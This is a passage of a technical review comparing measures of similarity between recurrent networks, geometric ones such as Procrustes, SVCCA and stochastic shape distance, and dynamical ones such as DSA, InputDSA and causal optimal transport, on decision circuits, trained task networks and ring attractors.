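Ostrow and colleagues tested whether DSA could sort such circuits without a separate analysis of deviations. They simulated 100 circuits of each kind, with 200 noisy trials per circuit, and fitted DSA's linear models with 100 delays and 50 retained directions. They compared the circuits in pairs, using DSA on the single trials and Procrustes distance on the averages. The Procrustes distances did not separate the three kinds, but a linear classifier identified the kind of circuit almost perfectly from the DSA distances.

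Procrustes distance was certain to fail, because the inputs had removed every difference between the averages. DSA also had more data. Since the averages match, any difference between the fitted matrices must come from single trials' deviations from them, and without noise DSA could not have distinguished the circuits. The experiment therefore shows that single trials contain the missing information and that DSA can use it, but not that a geometric measure would fail if given the same trials.

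The classes also differed widely from one another. In the equations that Ostrow and colleagues list, all line attractors share one matrix and all leaky circuits share another, so the coefficients vary only among the bistable circuits. A harder test would have included slightly leaky integrators, which lie between the line attractor and the single stable point.

### Adding the spread across trials

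Stochastic shape distance (SSD) is a geometric measure that does use single trials. It extends Procrustes distance by comparing how the states spread out across trials as well as where their average lies. Its inventors designed it for noisy responses to static stimuli, but Nejatbakhsh and colleagues apply it to trajectories by treating each time step as a separate condition:

d² = min Σₜ [ (2 − α) ‖m₁(t) − Q m₂(t)‖² + α B²(P₁(t), Q P₂(t) Qᵀ) ]

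The minimum is over rotations and reflections Q, with the same Q used at every time step. m₁ and m₂ are the two networks' average states, and P₁ and P₂ are the covariances of their states across trials. B, the Bures distance, measures the mismatch between two covariances. For a single unit, B is the difference between the standard deviations. The weight α ranges from 0, where SSD depends only on the averages and equals Procrustes distance up to a constant factor, to 2, where it depends only on the covariances.

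As in the one-unit systems of the previous section, the spread does not depend on the input. If two circuits start with the same spread and receive the same noise, a difference in spread can only come from recurrence.

For example, suppose all three decision circuits start at the origin and receive equal, independent noise at every step. After 20 steps, the first unit's standard deviation is about 8.2 times that of the single-step noise in the bistable circuit, 4.5 times in the line attractor and 4.3 times in the leaky circuit. The bistable circuit is easy to distinguish, but the other two are so close that separating them would take many trials, or longer ones.

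In *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry*, Lipshutz, Nejatbakhsh and Williams (2024) showed in two examples that SSD can separate recurrent from external contributions to noisy dynamics, even though it does not explicitly account for time. So under shared noise, a geometric measure, and not only a dynamical one, can separate the original three circuits if it includes the spread of trajectories around their average.

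### Tuning the noise as well

Nejatbakhsh and colleagues then removed this clue. They again took a bistable circuit as the reference, with covariance P(t), and tuned both the inputs and the noise of a line attractor and a leaky circuit. The noise each circuit needs in one step has the covariance

ΣΣᵀ = P(t+1) − M P(t) Mᵀ

The last term is the spread that the circuit's recurrence alone would produce from the current spread, and the noise adds the rest. A circuit whose recurrence shrinks deviations quickly needs more noise than one that preserves them. With this adjustment, all three circuits have the same average and covariance at every step, so neither Procrustes distance nor SSD can distinguish them.

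Tuning the noise has a limit that tuning the input lacks, because noise can add variance but cannot remove it. The right-hand side must therefore never be negative. In the line attractor that Nejatbakhsh and colleagues used, the first unit receives no recurrent contribution, so its variance can never fall. Trials of a bistable circuit can spread apart and then bunch together around a stable point, and no choice of independent noise would let this line attractor reproduce the bunching. The harder version is therefore possible only while the reference circuit's spread changes in a way that the others can match.

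As in the one-unit systems with matched variances, the circuits still differ in how a trial's deviation at one time relates to its deviation later. Causal optimal transport distance, the causal measure from the previous section, includes this relation. For N units and T time steps, it uses the NT × NT covariance matrix of entire trials, which contains the covariance of every unit at every time with every other unit at every other time. It writes this matrix as LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal. The measure then replaces the spread term of SSD with

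min ‖L₁ − Q L₂ R‖²

where Q rotates the states by the same amount at every time step. R can rotate the random influences within each time step but cannot exchange influences from different times, which is what makes the distance causal.

For a linear circuit, the entries of L have a simple meaning. Up to a rotation of the noise, the block for a kick at time s and its effect at time t is

M^(t−s) Σ(s)

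This is a random perturbation of typical size, introduced at time s, after the recurrent dynamics have acted on it for t − s steps. The measure compares how such perturbations develop, much as residual dynamics do, and it separated all three circuits in the harder version.

The formula also shows a weakness, because a difference in either M or Σ can produce a large distance. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues demonstrated both cases with one-unit systems, in which each step multiplies the state by −a and adds noise. In the first test, a ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and they adjusted the noise to keep the variance at 1. Causal optimal transport and DSA separated these systems, while Procrustes distance and SSD did not. Over two steps, the systems with a = 0.1 and a = 0.9 have an SSD of zero but a causal distance of 0.98 at α = 1.

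In the second test, all systems had a = 0.3 but different amounts of noise. Causal optimal transport and SSD distinguished the systems, but DSA and Procrustes distance did not. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues count this against DSA because it misses a real difference. However, DSA's result is correct if the question is whether two networks have the same recurrent dynamics, and the causal optimal transport result could be misleading. A large causal optimal transport distance is evidence of different recurrence only if the networks are known to have similar noise.

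DSA could also separate the three circuits with tuned noise, but only at some of the settings that Nejatbakhsh and colleagues tried, which varied the number of delays and the number of directions retained. They could identify the best settings because they already knew that the circuits differed. A researcher comparing two unfamiliar networks needs another criterion, such as how well the fitted model predicts the next state, which Ostrow and colleagues recommend. But the settings that predict best may not separate the circuits best, because a model can predict well by capturing the movement that all three circuits share.

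Causal optimal transport avoids these two settings but needs many trials to estimate the covariance matrix, which has 5,000 rows and about 12.5 million distinct entries for 50 units and 100 time steps. The distance also uses only averages and covariances, which fully describe Gaussian distributions but not others. In a bistable circuit, for example, if some trials end at the wrong stable point, the states form two clusters, and few trials may lie near the average between them.

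In a test on large trained networks, the covariance across time mattered less than in the decision circuits. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues compared two versions of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns random noise into an image step by step, on ten prompts such as "bird" and "car". For each prompt and version, they collected three sets of 60 trajectories and reduced them to ten principal components. Causal optimal transport placed trajectories from the same prompt close together, even across the two versions. SSD did the same without using any relation between time steps, so the spread at each step was enough to identify the prompts in this case. Neither Procrustes distance nor DSA grouped the trajectories by prompt.

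### When networks receive the same input

The inputs to the decision circuits were chosen to hide the differences between them. Networks trained on one task usually receive the same stimuli, which makes an exact match between average trajectories much harder. In a simple recurrent network with fixed input weights, a constant stimulus gives a constant drive, so it cannot produce the input that rises from 0.1 to 2.9 and then falls to 0.59. If the leaky circuit received the same constant evidence as the bistable circuit, it would settle at a low level and its average trajectory would differ.

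A researcher who has access to the network also doesn't need natural noise. Running the same trial twice, once with a small change to the state, shows directly how a perturbation develops under a given input. For trained networks, the three circuits therefore mainly show the limits of what a match between recorded averages can establish. They are weaker evidence that networks with matching averages often have different dynamics.

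The ambiguity is more serious when the recorded units receive input from other parts of a larger system, because those parts can turn a constant stimulus into a changing drive. The prefrontal analysis suggests this happens during eye movements. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* reports a related problem with recordings from subjects who had to use different evidence in different contexts. In models of such decisions, a piece of evidence pushes the state in one direction, and the recurrent dynamics set a second direction along which pushes have a lasting effect. The effect of the evidence depends on how much the two directions overlap, and context could change either one. The analysis of the recordings could not distinguish these two explanations, although nobody had tuned the inputs to make them look alike.

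Artificial networks trained on the same task can also receive different inputs if their actions determine what they receive next. For example, two agents searching for the source of a smell take different routes and so encounter different smells.

### Modelling the input explicitly

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, designed their extension of DSA for such cases. Its two matrices, A for recurrence and B for input, enter the rule

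x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

As in DSA, the state can first receive extra coordinates. To align two fitted systems, the method compares the matrices

K = [B, AB, A²B, …]

The first block contains the immediate effect of a pulse of input, the second its effect one step later, and so on. InputDSA finds the rotation or reflection C that minimises ‖CK₁ − K₂‖, then compares the recurrent matrices and the input matrices separately under that alignment. Causal optimal transport compares responses to random kicks in a similar way, but with InputDSA the researcher knows the input. Finding C is an ordinary Procrustes problem with an exact solution and takes about a millisecond, compared with about a second for DSA's search.

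Input that reaches an unrecorded unit at one step can affect a recorded unit at the next, so a simple regression mixes the effect of the input with the recurrent dynamics of the unrecorded units. Huang and colleagues therefore use a technique from control engineering that first infers a hidden state from past inputs and recordings, then estimates A and B.

Huang and colleagues tested this on random networks of 20 units, recording only two units from each. They combined two recurrent matrices with two input matrices to make four kinds of network, and ran each kind four times with different random inputs. They then scored how well each method grouped the runs, on a scale where 1 means tight, widely separated groups. These are the scores for one representative set of networks.

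| Method | Grouping by recurrence | Grouping by input effect |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | 0.60 | not available |
| Regression with input | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| InputDSA with hidden-state estimation | 0.94 | 0.83 |

InputDSA also separated the groups best on average over 100 such sets. DSA ignored the input but still found much of the grouping by recurrence. The inputs differed from run to run but were all smoothed random noise of the same kind, so they did not systematically favour one grouping over another. By contrast, each kind of decision circuit has its own characteristic input. For networks that receive similar inputs, the main advantage of InputDSA is that it separately compares the input's effects, which DSA cannot do.

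The exact input is often unavailable in brain recordings, so Huang and colleagues also tested how errors in the input affect the measured distances. They added various noise and distortions to the inputs of the random networks and compared the resulting distances with those from the true inputs. The correlation between the two generally stayed above 0.75 until the error was about as large as the input. In networks trained to control reaching movements, they replaced the input with other variables, such as the network's output or the arm's position. The distances between recurrent dynamics still correlated strongly with the original ones, even when the replacement was random numbers.

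That last result is reassuring for anyone who wants to compare networks' recurrence but has only an imperfect record of their input. It also suggests that the input made little difference to the recurrent comparison in those networks, because random numbers contain no information about the input. The comparison of input effects depended more on having a good substitute for the input.

Huang and colleagues trained 15 recurrent networks to find the source of an odour in simulated turbulent wind, then compared the five best with five that never succeeded. The successful agents found the source in 20% to 65% of their attempts. Inputs affected their states in similar ways, which differed clearly from the effects in the failed agents. Inputs also strongly drove more dimensions of the successful networks. The recurrent dynamics of the two groups did not differ significantly. The sample is small,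 but an analysis of recurrence alone would have missed how inputs affected the two groups differently.

Huang and colleagues also used InputDSA to find a change within single decisions. They analysed recordings from four rats that heard clicks on both sides and had to turn towards the side with more of them. An earlier study had estimated from brain activity when the rat committed to a choice in each trial. After that moment, the clicks influenced the recorded activity less and the recurrent dynamics became longer-lasting. A measure of how strongly inputs could steer the activity fell by a median of 48%. The simpler regression, without the hidden-state step, did not show a similar change.

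Even with the input, the method does not settle every case. It assumes that inputs add to the recurrent contribution, so it may miss inputs that change the recurrent dynamics, for instance by multiplying activity. The input must also vary enough to show its effects, and it must not be a linear function of the state. The tuned inputs in the decision circuits come close to violating the last condition. Early in a trial, apart from the small constant push from the evidence, the average of the bistable circuit grows by about 5.5% per step. The first unit of the leaky circuit would shrink by 0.5% per step without input, so to match this growth its tuned input must be about 6% of the average state at every step. No regression on the averages can distinguish a leaky circuit with that input from a circuit that grows by 5.5% per step without any such input.

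Single trials distinguish the circuits. In the leaky circuit, a trial that happens to be above the average receives only the input that produces the average trajectory, so its deviation decays. An unstable circuit without that input would amplify the deviation. Even a researcher with a perfect record of the input therefore needs variation that the input does not follow, from noise or deliberate perturbations, to separate recurrence from input in these circuits.

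## Different architectures on three tasks, with similar fixed points and different geometry

The decision circuits had matching trajectories and different dynamics, but only because researchers had tuned their inputs. Networks that learned their tasks without such tuning showed the opposite pattern, with different geometry and similar fixed points. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained thousands of these networks to find out which properties depend on the architecture and which on the task.

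They asked because neuroscientists often report that a trained network resembles a brain circuit. If the two share a property that varies between architectures, the resemblance may help us learn how the circuit is built. But if every network acquires that property from the task, the resemblance is expected, and we can learn little from it about the circuit's construction.

### The networks and the tasks

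The simplest of the four architectures is the plain, or vanilla, recurrent network. The other three have gates, which let a unit hold on to its old value. In the update-gate network (UGRNN), each unit follows the rule

h(t) = g h(t−1) + (1 − g) c(t)

where c(t) is the value that a vanilla network would compute, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current input and the previous state. When g is near 1, the unit barely changes. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) adds a gate that controls how much of the old state enters c(t). The long short-term memory network (LSTM) has separate gates for keeping old content and admitting new content. It also stores two numbers per unit, an internal memory and the value that other units receive.

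Maheswaranathan and colleagues combined the four architectures with two activation functions (tanh or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero), three sizes (64, 128 or 256 units) and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, giving 96 configurations. They tuned the training settings separately for each configuration and then trained it from 30 random seeds, giving 2,880 networks per task.

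| Task | Input | Required output | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit flip-flop | Occasional pulses of 1 or −1 on three channels | The last pulse on each channel | 100 |
| Sine-wave generation | A constant number x between 0 and 1 | A sine wave with 0.01 + 0.04x cycles per step | 500 |
| Context-dependent integration | Two noisy streams and a cue that selects one | The running total of the selected stream | 30 |

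To compare geometry, they gave the networks the same inputs and computed SVCCA, keeping enough directions to cover about 95% of the variance. The distance between two networks was one minus the average correlation. They then mapped the networks with multidimensional scaling, which places each network as a dot so that the distances between dots match the measured distances as closely as possible. CKA grouped the networks in much the same way.

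To compare the networks' dynamics, they searched each network for fixed points. During the search, they set pulses and noise to zero and held constant the inputs that define a condition, such as the cue or the requested frequency.

### Eight memories on a cube

A one-bit memory needs only one unit. Under the rule x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)), any positive state converges to about 0.96 and any negative state to about −0.96. A state of exactly 0 stays there, but any small perturbation sends it toward one of these two values. An input pulse changes the memory by pushing the state across this unstable fixed point.

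Three such units side by side make a three-bit memory. Each unit can be at any of its three fixed points, so the system has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fixed points, arranged in a cube.

| Position | Number | Unstable directions | Where a small nudge leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 8 | 0 | Back to the same corner |
| Middles of edges | 12 | 1 | Either end of the edge |
| Middles of faces | 6 | 2 | One of the face's four corners |
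| Centre | 1 | 3 | One of the eight corners |

A saddle is a fixed point that attracts the state along some directions and repels it along others. In a network with many units, all the unstable points in the table can be saddles, because they can still attract the state along directions unrelated to the memory.

Trained networks spread each bit over many units, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues found much the same arrangement of fixed points in them. A representative network had the eight stable fixed points, and saddles with one, two or three unstable directions that routed activity towards the stable points. The exact number of fixed points can depend on the network and on how thorough the search is. Sussillo and Barak analysed a flip-flop network in this way in 2013 and, according to reading notes by xanderladd in *Review 36*, found 26 fixed points from 600 starting states, which is one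 fewer than in the ideal cube.

To compare networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues turned each arrangement into a graph. They started the network 100 times a small distance from each fixed point and recorded where it ended up. The fraction of runs that went from fixed point i to fixed point j became the entry Mᵢⱼ of a matrix, and the distance between two networks was

d = ‖M₁ − M₂‖

In the ideal cube, a corner leads only to itself. The row for the middle of an edge has two entries of 0.5, the row for the middle of a face has four entries of 0.25, and the row for the centre has eight entries of 0.125.

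Because each row comes from 100 runs, sampling error alone would typically produce a distance of about 0.48 between two identical networks with the ideal cube structure. If one of the edge saddles led to a wrong corner half the time, the distance would rise to about 0.85. The measure can therefore detect a single rewired saddle if the networks otherwise match.

The weights can also depend on geometry. Suppose a face is skewed so that its sides meet at 60 degrees, and nudges from its middle are equally likely in every direction within the face. Two opposite corners then receive a third of the runs each and the other two a sixth each, even though the saddle still leads to the same four corners.

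### What SVCCA separated and the graphs did not

All architectures roughly traced out the corners of a cube, but on the SVCCA map the networks formed groups by architecture and by activation function. These groups were much closer together on the map made from the fixed-point graphs.

Skewed or stretched cubes cannot explain the SVCCA result. An invertible linear map turns any skewed cube into any other, and CCA is invariant to such maps. If the states were only ever at the corners, and SVCCA kept all three directions of the cube, comparing two skewed cubes would give a perfect score. The differences must come from something else, such as corners that do not form even a skewed cube, curved paths between the corners, or additional directions in which the activity varies.

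Those differences are real. For example, a GRU and a vanilla network take different paths from one memory to another in response to a pulse. The graph shows only where the network can end up, not the path it takes, so the two measures disagree partly because they describe different parts of the same trial.

### The flip-flop networks under DSA

Ostrow and colleagues repeated the comparison by training 240 flip-flop networks of their own, each with 50 units. They varied the architecture, activation function, learning rate and random seed, and kept only networks with a mean squared error below 0.05. They gave all the networks the same 64 input sequences. The first three principal components captured 95.9% of the variance on average, which is consistent with a three-dimensional cube.

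The networks again clustered by architecture and activation function under Procrustes distance. Under DSA they intermingled, with distances close to zero. Ostrow and colleagues then trained two linear classifiers on the table of distances, one to predict each network's architecture and the other its activation function. Both were highly accurate with Procrustes distances and close to chance with DSA distances.

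The DSA result adds to the earlier one because DSA uses recorded trajectories instead of a search for fixed points. It can compare networks with different numbers of fixed points, and its linear model includes movement between the memories as well as behaviour close to them. In the preprint, Ostrow and colleagues also varied DSA's settings for ten of the flip-flop models and found that prediction quality soon levelled off, so many settings predicted about equally well. That supports their choice of settings, although settings that predict equally well could still give different distances between networks.

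However, the two studies are not fully independent. Ostrow and colleagues were mainly testing DSA. They took from the 2019 study the assumption that flip-flop networks have equivalent dynamics, so they counted DSA's low distances as correct. Someone who doubted the original claim could read the same low distances as evidence that DSA missed real differences, particularly since the analysis reduced each network to ten principal components. DSA's success on the decision circuits makes it unlikely that it misses all differences, but those circuits differed from one another much more than the flip-flop networks did.

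Even when classification is at chance, networks may also differ in ways unrelated to architecture. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences in 3,400 networks, most of them vanilla RNNs. For each version of a task, they trained 50 networks that differed only in their random seeds. To see how large a DSA distance could arise by chance, they split individual networks' trajectories in half and compared the halves. These distances were roughly 0.01 on the flip-flop task. Across the four tasks they studied, distances between networks were on average about ten times as large as distances within networks.

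So networks with the same architecture, trained on the same task, can have measurably different dynamics, and "close to zero" does not mean "identical". This is compatible with the finding of Ostrow and colleagues, who asked whether the differences depend on architecture. It does not contradict the fixed-point graphs, since DSA also responds to differences in speed that leave the graph unchanged.

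Geometry and dynamics also responded differently to changes in training. When Huang and colleagues gave networks more input and output channels, DSA distances between the networks fell in all four tasks, while distances between their weights grew. Larger networks likewise had more similar dynamics when the researchers held constant how strongly training reshaped the networks' internal features. SVCCA distances did not consistently follow these trends, so a researcher could get the wrong answer by using SVCCA to judge whether a harder task makes networks converge on the same dynamics.

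### Sine waves from an unstable centre

In the sine-wave task, the input specifies a frequency between one cycle every 100 steps and one every 20. For each frequency, the states of the trained networks moved around a circle, and the circles were stacked along a third dimension. Maheswaranathan and colleagues excluded LSTMs with ReLU, which did not learn the task well. SVCCA separated the remaining networks by architecture and activation function, as it had on the flip-flop task.

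For each frequency, they found a single fixed point inside the circle. The Jacobian there had one complex pair of eigenvalues with magnitude slightly above 1, so a state near the fixed point spirals outwards. For a wave with one cycle every 20 steps, the pair's angle should be 2π/20, or about 0.31 radians. The measured angles matched the requested frequencies well in all architectures, and maps based on the fixed points showed no grouping by architecture or activation function.

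The eigenvalues cannot be the whole explanation of the wave. If the magnitude were 1.01, for example, a purely linear network would multiply the size of its oscillation by about 145 over the 500 steps of a trial. The nonlinear part of the network has to stop this growth and hold the state on the circle. It can also change the speed. Consider a rotation in which the state at distance r from the centre turns by

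ω₀ + c r²

radians per step. One network has ω₀ = 0.20 and c = 0, and another has ω₀ = 0.19 and c = 0.01. On a circle with r = 1, both turn by 0.20 radians per step and produce the same wave, but their Jacobians at the centre have different angles.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the angle at the fixed point deviated slightly from the requested frequency, and that the deviation varied systematically across architectures and activation functions. They took this variation as a sign that the architectures rely to different degrees on the nonlinear part of their dynamics. A map based only on which fixed points exist cannot show this effect.

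Such a map also gives little information about the circle itself. The state could spiral away from an unstable fixed point onto a stable closed loop, but it could also escape far away or settle somewhere else. The evidence for the loop comes from the trajectories and from the networks' success at the task.

The comparison of one GRU and one vanilla network, in which only the full DSA procedure found a close similarity, used this task. As a control, Ostrow and colleagues tested whether frequency content alone would reveal the similarity. They computed the power spectrum of each network's activity, which shows how strongly each frequency is present, and compared the spectra by an angular Procrustes distance. The distance was 1.41, close to its maximum of π/2, or about 1.57. The networks had learned to produce the same waves, but their spectra looked almost unrelated by this measure. A power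 spectrum does not contain the relation between successive states that DSA fits.

### Integration, where the dynamics also varied

In the context-dependent integration task, trained networks of all architectures stored the running total along rows of fixed points, one for each cue, that approximated line attractors. SVCCA again grouped the networks by architecture and activation function. This time, the comparison of fixed points also grouped them by activation function, though not strongly by architecture.

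Even so, tanh and ReLU networks may have the same attractors. For this task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues built each graph by joining fixed points that were nearest neighbours, so the graphs depend on distances in state space. Suppose a search finds four fixed points along a line, at positions 0, 1, 3 and 4, and each is joined to its nearest neighbour. The points form two separate pairs. If the positions are 0, 2, 3 and 5 instead, the same rule joins all four in a chain. Both sets could come from the same line attractor. The grouping may therefore partly reflect how the fixed points are spaced, which depends on geometry and on where the search happened to find them.

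The Jacobians revealed a clearer difference. Near a fixed point, a small input pulse u becomes, after k steps,

Jᵏu = Σₐ λₐᵏ rₐ (ℓₐ · u)

Each term of the sum is called a mode. The left eigenvector ℓₐ determines how much of the input enters the mode, the right eigenvector rₐ is the direction of the resulting activity, and the eigenvalue λₐ determines how long that activity lasts. A mode with λₐ = 1 stores its input indefinitely, and one with λₐ = 0.99 still keeps 74% of it after a 30-step trial.

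Vanilla networks stored the running total in a single mode with an eigenvalue of 1, while gated networks had many more eigenvalues near 1. To see how many modes mattered, Maheswaranathan and colleagues set the eigenvalues to zero one at a time, starting with the smallest, and checked how well the remaining modes could integrate a pulse of size 1. Vanilla networks needed only one mode, but gated networks distributed the integration across several. For example, five modes that each contribute 0.2 to the output store the same total as one mode that contributes 1.

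The equation for the UGRNN suggests why gates have this effect. If g has the same constant value for all units, the Jacobian is

J = g I + (1 − g) K

where K is the Jacobian of c. An eigenvalue μ of K then becomes the eigenvalue g + (1 − g)μ of J. With g = 0.95, even a direction with μ = 0, which a vanilla network would forget in one step, gets an eigenvalue of 0.95. Real gates vary with the state and between units, so this is only an approximation, but it shows that a gated network can have slow dynamics in many directions just because its units tend to keep their old values.

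Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe the gated and vanilla solutions as essentially the same strategy carried out in different numbers of dimensions. This fairly describes how the networks integrate the selected input, but the difference matters more for how they respond to noise. Under the approximation above, the two networks would have the same line attractor, but a push away from the line in a direction with μ = 0 would still have 60% of its size after ten steps in the gated network and would vanish after one step in the vanilla network.

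### Trained and untrained networks

The same task produced the study's most striking example of a misleading geometric score. Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran the integration inputs through vanilla networks with tanh or ReLU, some trained and some with their random starting weights. On the SVCCA map, trained ReLU networks were closer to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks. In one set of four networks, the trained tanh network was more similar to both untrained networks than to the trained ReLU network.

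If a score places a trained network closer to an untrained one than to another trained one, it does not measure how well the trained networks share a solution, because the untrained network cannot do the task. One probable reason for such a score is that random networks also respond to their inputs. Their states carry information about recent stimuli, and the activation function shapes those states before training begins. The resulting similarities may survive training, because training only needs to change the activity enough to produce the right output.

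The result undermines a common inference in neuroscience, that a high similarity score between a trained network and a brain recording is evidence that both perform the same computation. An untrained network with the same architecture is a useful baseline, because only the part of the score above this baseline can be due to training. SVCCA may still be accurate as a measure of shape, since the trained and untrained ReLU networks may really have similar states.

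The same precaution applies to dynamical measures. In *Identifying task-specific dynamics in recurrent neural networks using Dynamical Similarity Analysis*, Ghalambor, Fakharian and colleagues (2024) applied DSA to five kinds of network on six tasks. For most pairs of tasks, DSA could already separate the dynamics before training, which they attribute to differences in the inputs. Training increased the separation for some pairs and reduced it for others. When two tasks shared components, the separation after training depended largely on how the weights were initialized. This experiment compared tasks, whereas the 2019 study compared networks on one task, but it shows that a DSA distance can also come from inputs and initial weights.

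### How far "universal" goes

Maheswaranathan and colleagues borrowed the word "universality" from physics, where materials as different as water and magnets follow identical laws at certain phase transitions. Their claims were cautious. They conclude in the abstract that the structure of fixed points and the linear dynamics near them "often appears universal across all architectures", and in the discussion they describe "hints of universality". Later summaries tend to make stronger claims. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of how networks compute and learn, networks trained on the same task "converge to dynamically equivalent solutions".

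The 2019 study supports a claim about the large majority of its networks, but not all of them, because it left some out of the comparison. Its graph distance requires two networks to have the same number of fixed points, a restriction that Maheswaranathan and colleagues call a major limitation. They therefore discarded every network that did not have the most common number. These made up less than 10% of the population, but they were the networks most likely to have a different structure. Some may have been ordinary networks in which the search missed a saddle. Others may have had extra memories or lacked one of the usual saddles.

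The way they matched fixed points between networks is less of a problem. Finding the best match between two graphs is hard in general, so they sorted each network's fixed points by output. A stable point with output (1, −1, 1) in one network is then matched to the stable point with the same output in another. Sorting can go wrong when two outputs are almost equal, but a wrong match usually makes the graphs look more different. The distance under the best match can never be larger than under this one, so the procedure is unlikely to have created the similarity.

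A larger gap is that the graph omits how quickly the state settles. The rule x(t+1) = tanh(1.1x(t)) also stores one bit, with stable fixed points at about 0.50 and −0.50 and an unstable one at 0. It has the same graph as tanh(2x), and the two systems are topologically conjugate. Yet a small deviation from a stable point keeps 82% of its size at each step under the slower rule and 17% under the faster one. If a second pulse arrived soon after the first, the slower system would be much less settled than the faster one. The graph also omits how far the state swings before it settles, and because the researchers set the pulses to zero, it does not show how a pulse moves the state between memories.

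The task accounts for some of the agreement. A flip-flop network has to report eight combinations and hold each one steady until the next pulse, so eight stable fixed points are an obvious solution. But *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes flip-flop networks that work without fixed-point attractors. Ordinary training can also produce different dynamics. *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) reports this for networks trained separately on the same task, using a flip-flop and three logic tasks.

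Other tasks produce much more variety. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 400 vanilla networks on each of three tasks. In one task, a network receives two pulses separated by a delay and must report which was larger. Networks solved this task with different kinds of attractors. Some stored the first pulse by staying near a fixed point, with a different point for each pulse size. Others kept moving around a closed loop whose position depended on the pulse.

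The structure of the dynamics can also depend on the architecture, which the three tasks of the 2019 study gave little reason to expect. In another task, the network had to measure the time between two pulses and then wait equally long before responding. Turner and colleagues summarised each network as a graph of its possible paths, and four graphs covered 93% of the vanilla networks. The most common solution among GRUs hardly ever appeared among vanilla networks, although some solutions occurred in all the architectures they tried.

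Turner and colleagues also trained networks on context-dependent integration and found only differences of degree, in line with the earlier study. They suggest that the important factor is when a task requires an informative output. Flip-flop, sine-wave and running-total tasks constrain the network at every step, whereas their own three tasks require an informative answer only at the end of the trial.

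An even smaller task shows how much freedom this gives. They trained 10,000 two-unit networks to start at the state (1, 0) and be at (0, 1) ten time units later. The networks were in nearly the same place at that time, but they behaved in three different ways. Some had a stable fixed point near the target and stopped there, some circled on a closed loop that came close to the target, and some passed through it on the way to zero.

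The suggestion remains a conjecture, but an experiment by Huang and colleagues fits it. In a task that involves comparing two pulses, they required networks to report the size of the difference as well as its sign. The additional output created more line attractors and made the networks' dynamics more similar under DSA. It also required the networks to remember more, so the experiment cannot show which of the two changes made the dynamics more similar. Lengthening the delay without adding an output had a similar effect.

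Networks with similar dynamics on training trials can still behave differently on longer ones. When Huang and colleagues made training change the networks' internal features more, DSA distances fell, but the networks' errors on trials longer than those used in training varied more. Huang and colleagues suspect that the networks had fitted the training trials too closely.

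## A ring attractor that is bent and then cut

DSA's low distances on the flip-flop task are hard to check because nobody knows in advance how similar the dynamics of two trained networks are. Ostrow and colleagues therefore also tested DSA on a hand-built network that they could alter in known ways. The network was a ring attractor, a standard model of how the brain tracks which way the head is facing. In one test they bent the shape of its activity without changing its dynamics, and in the other they cut its attractor open.

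### A bump that can rest at any angle

Each head-direction neuron fires most when the animal faces one direction. A ring attractor model arranges these neurons in a circle by preferred direction, and the connection between two neurons depends only on how far apart they are on the circle. These connections sustain a single bump of activity, whose position represents the animal's heading. Because the same connection rule applies everywhere on the circle, the bump can rest anywhere. Without external input, the model in *Synaptic ring attractor* settled into a stationary bump that was equally likely to form at any angle.

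Each position of the bump is one state of the network, and together these states form a closed loop of fixed points. *Interpretable Nonlinear Dynamic Modeling of Neural Trajectories* (2016) reduces the model to two variables:

da/dt = (a₀ − a) / τ₁ and dθ/dt = I(t) / τ₂

Here a is the overall activity in the bump, θ is the heading, I is the turning signal, and τ₁ and τ₂ set the speeds. A disturbance to a decays, but a change in θ stays until another input moves it, so the network can add up turns. The network also protects the memory by correcting most random noise. According to the review *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021), only about 1/N of the noise pushes the state along the ring in a network of N neurons.

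### Bending the recorded activity

Ostrow and colleagues simulated rings of 100 to 250 neurons with noise and a constant turning signal, which made the bump circle at a roughly constant speed. After the simulation, they passed each neuron's activity s through a sigmoid:

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−βs))

When β is small, the sigmoid is almost a straight line, r ≈ 1/2 + βs/4, so it only shifts and shrinks the ring. When β is large, it pushes each neuron towards fully on or fully off, which narrows the bump and bends the ring out of its plane. A cosine-shaped bump traces a flat circle, so two principal components capture all of its variance. If 15% of the neurons are fully on and the rest are off, the first two components capture only about 33%.

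Because the sigmoid is reversible, the bent recording is an exact relabelling of the original, so a measure of dynamics should not change. The researchers varied β from 0.1 to 4 and compared each recording with the one at 0.1. In the published version, the DSA distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12, while the Procrustes distance changed with β.

In their August 2023 preprint, Ostrow and colleagues wrote that the share of the variance in the first two components fell from 99% to 30%, although the supplement puts the lower figure at around 40%. The published version instead measures the ring's dimensionality by the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the components. This ratio equals 2 for a flat circle and rises as the ring bends.

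The preprint also gives standard deviations of 0.0175 for DSA and 0.13 for Procrustes distance, but they measure different things. The DSA figure covers all trials and all values of β, so it shows that DSA hardly changed. The Procrustes figure is the spread across trials at each value of β, so it shows how much the distance varied between simulations, not how far it rose as the ring bent.

DSA's preprocessing helps explain its success. Each neuron's activity is a sum of waves, cos kθ and sin kθ for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. When the bump moves by an angle ω per step, the k-th pair of waves rotates by kω. Bending changes the waves' amplitudes but not how fast they rotate. DSA rescales the directions it keeps to equal variance, which removes the differences in amplitude, provided it keeps enough directions to include the weak waves. Ostrow and colleagues used 10 delays and kept 1,000 directions,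 which is every direction in the embedding for 100 neurons and 40% of them for 250.

The turning signal is constant, so the bump circles at a steady speed. This motion is a limit cycle, a closed loop that the state keeps going round. A recording of it doesn't show that the bump would stay in place if the signal ended. The test therefore shows that DSA can recognise a noisy rotation after bending, but not that it can recognise a ring of fixed points.

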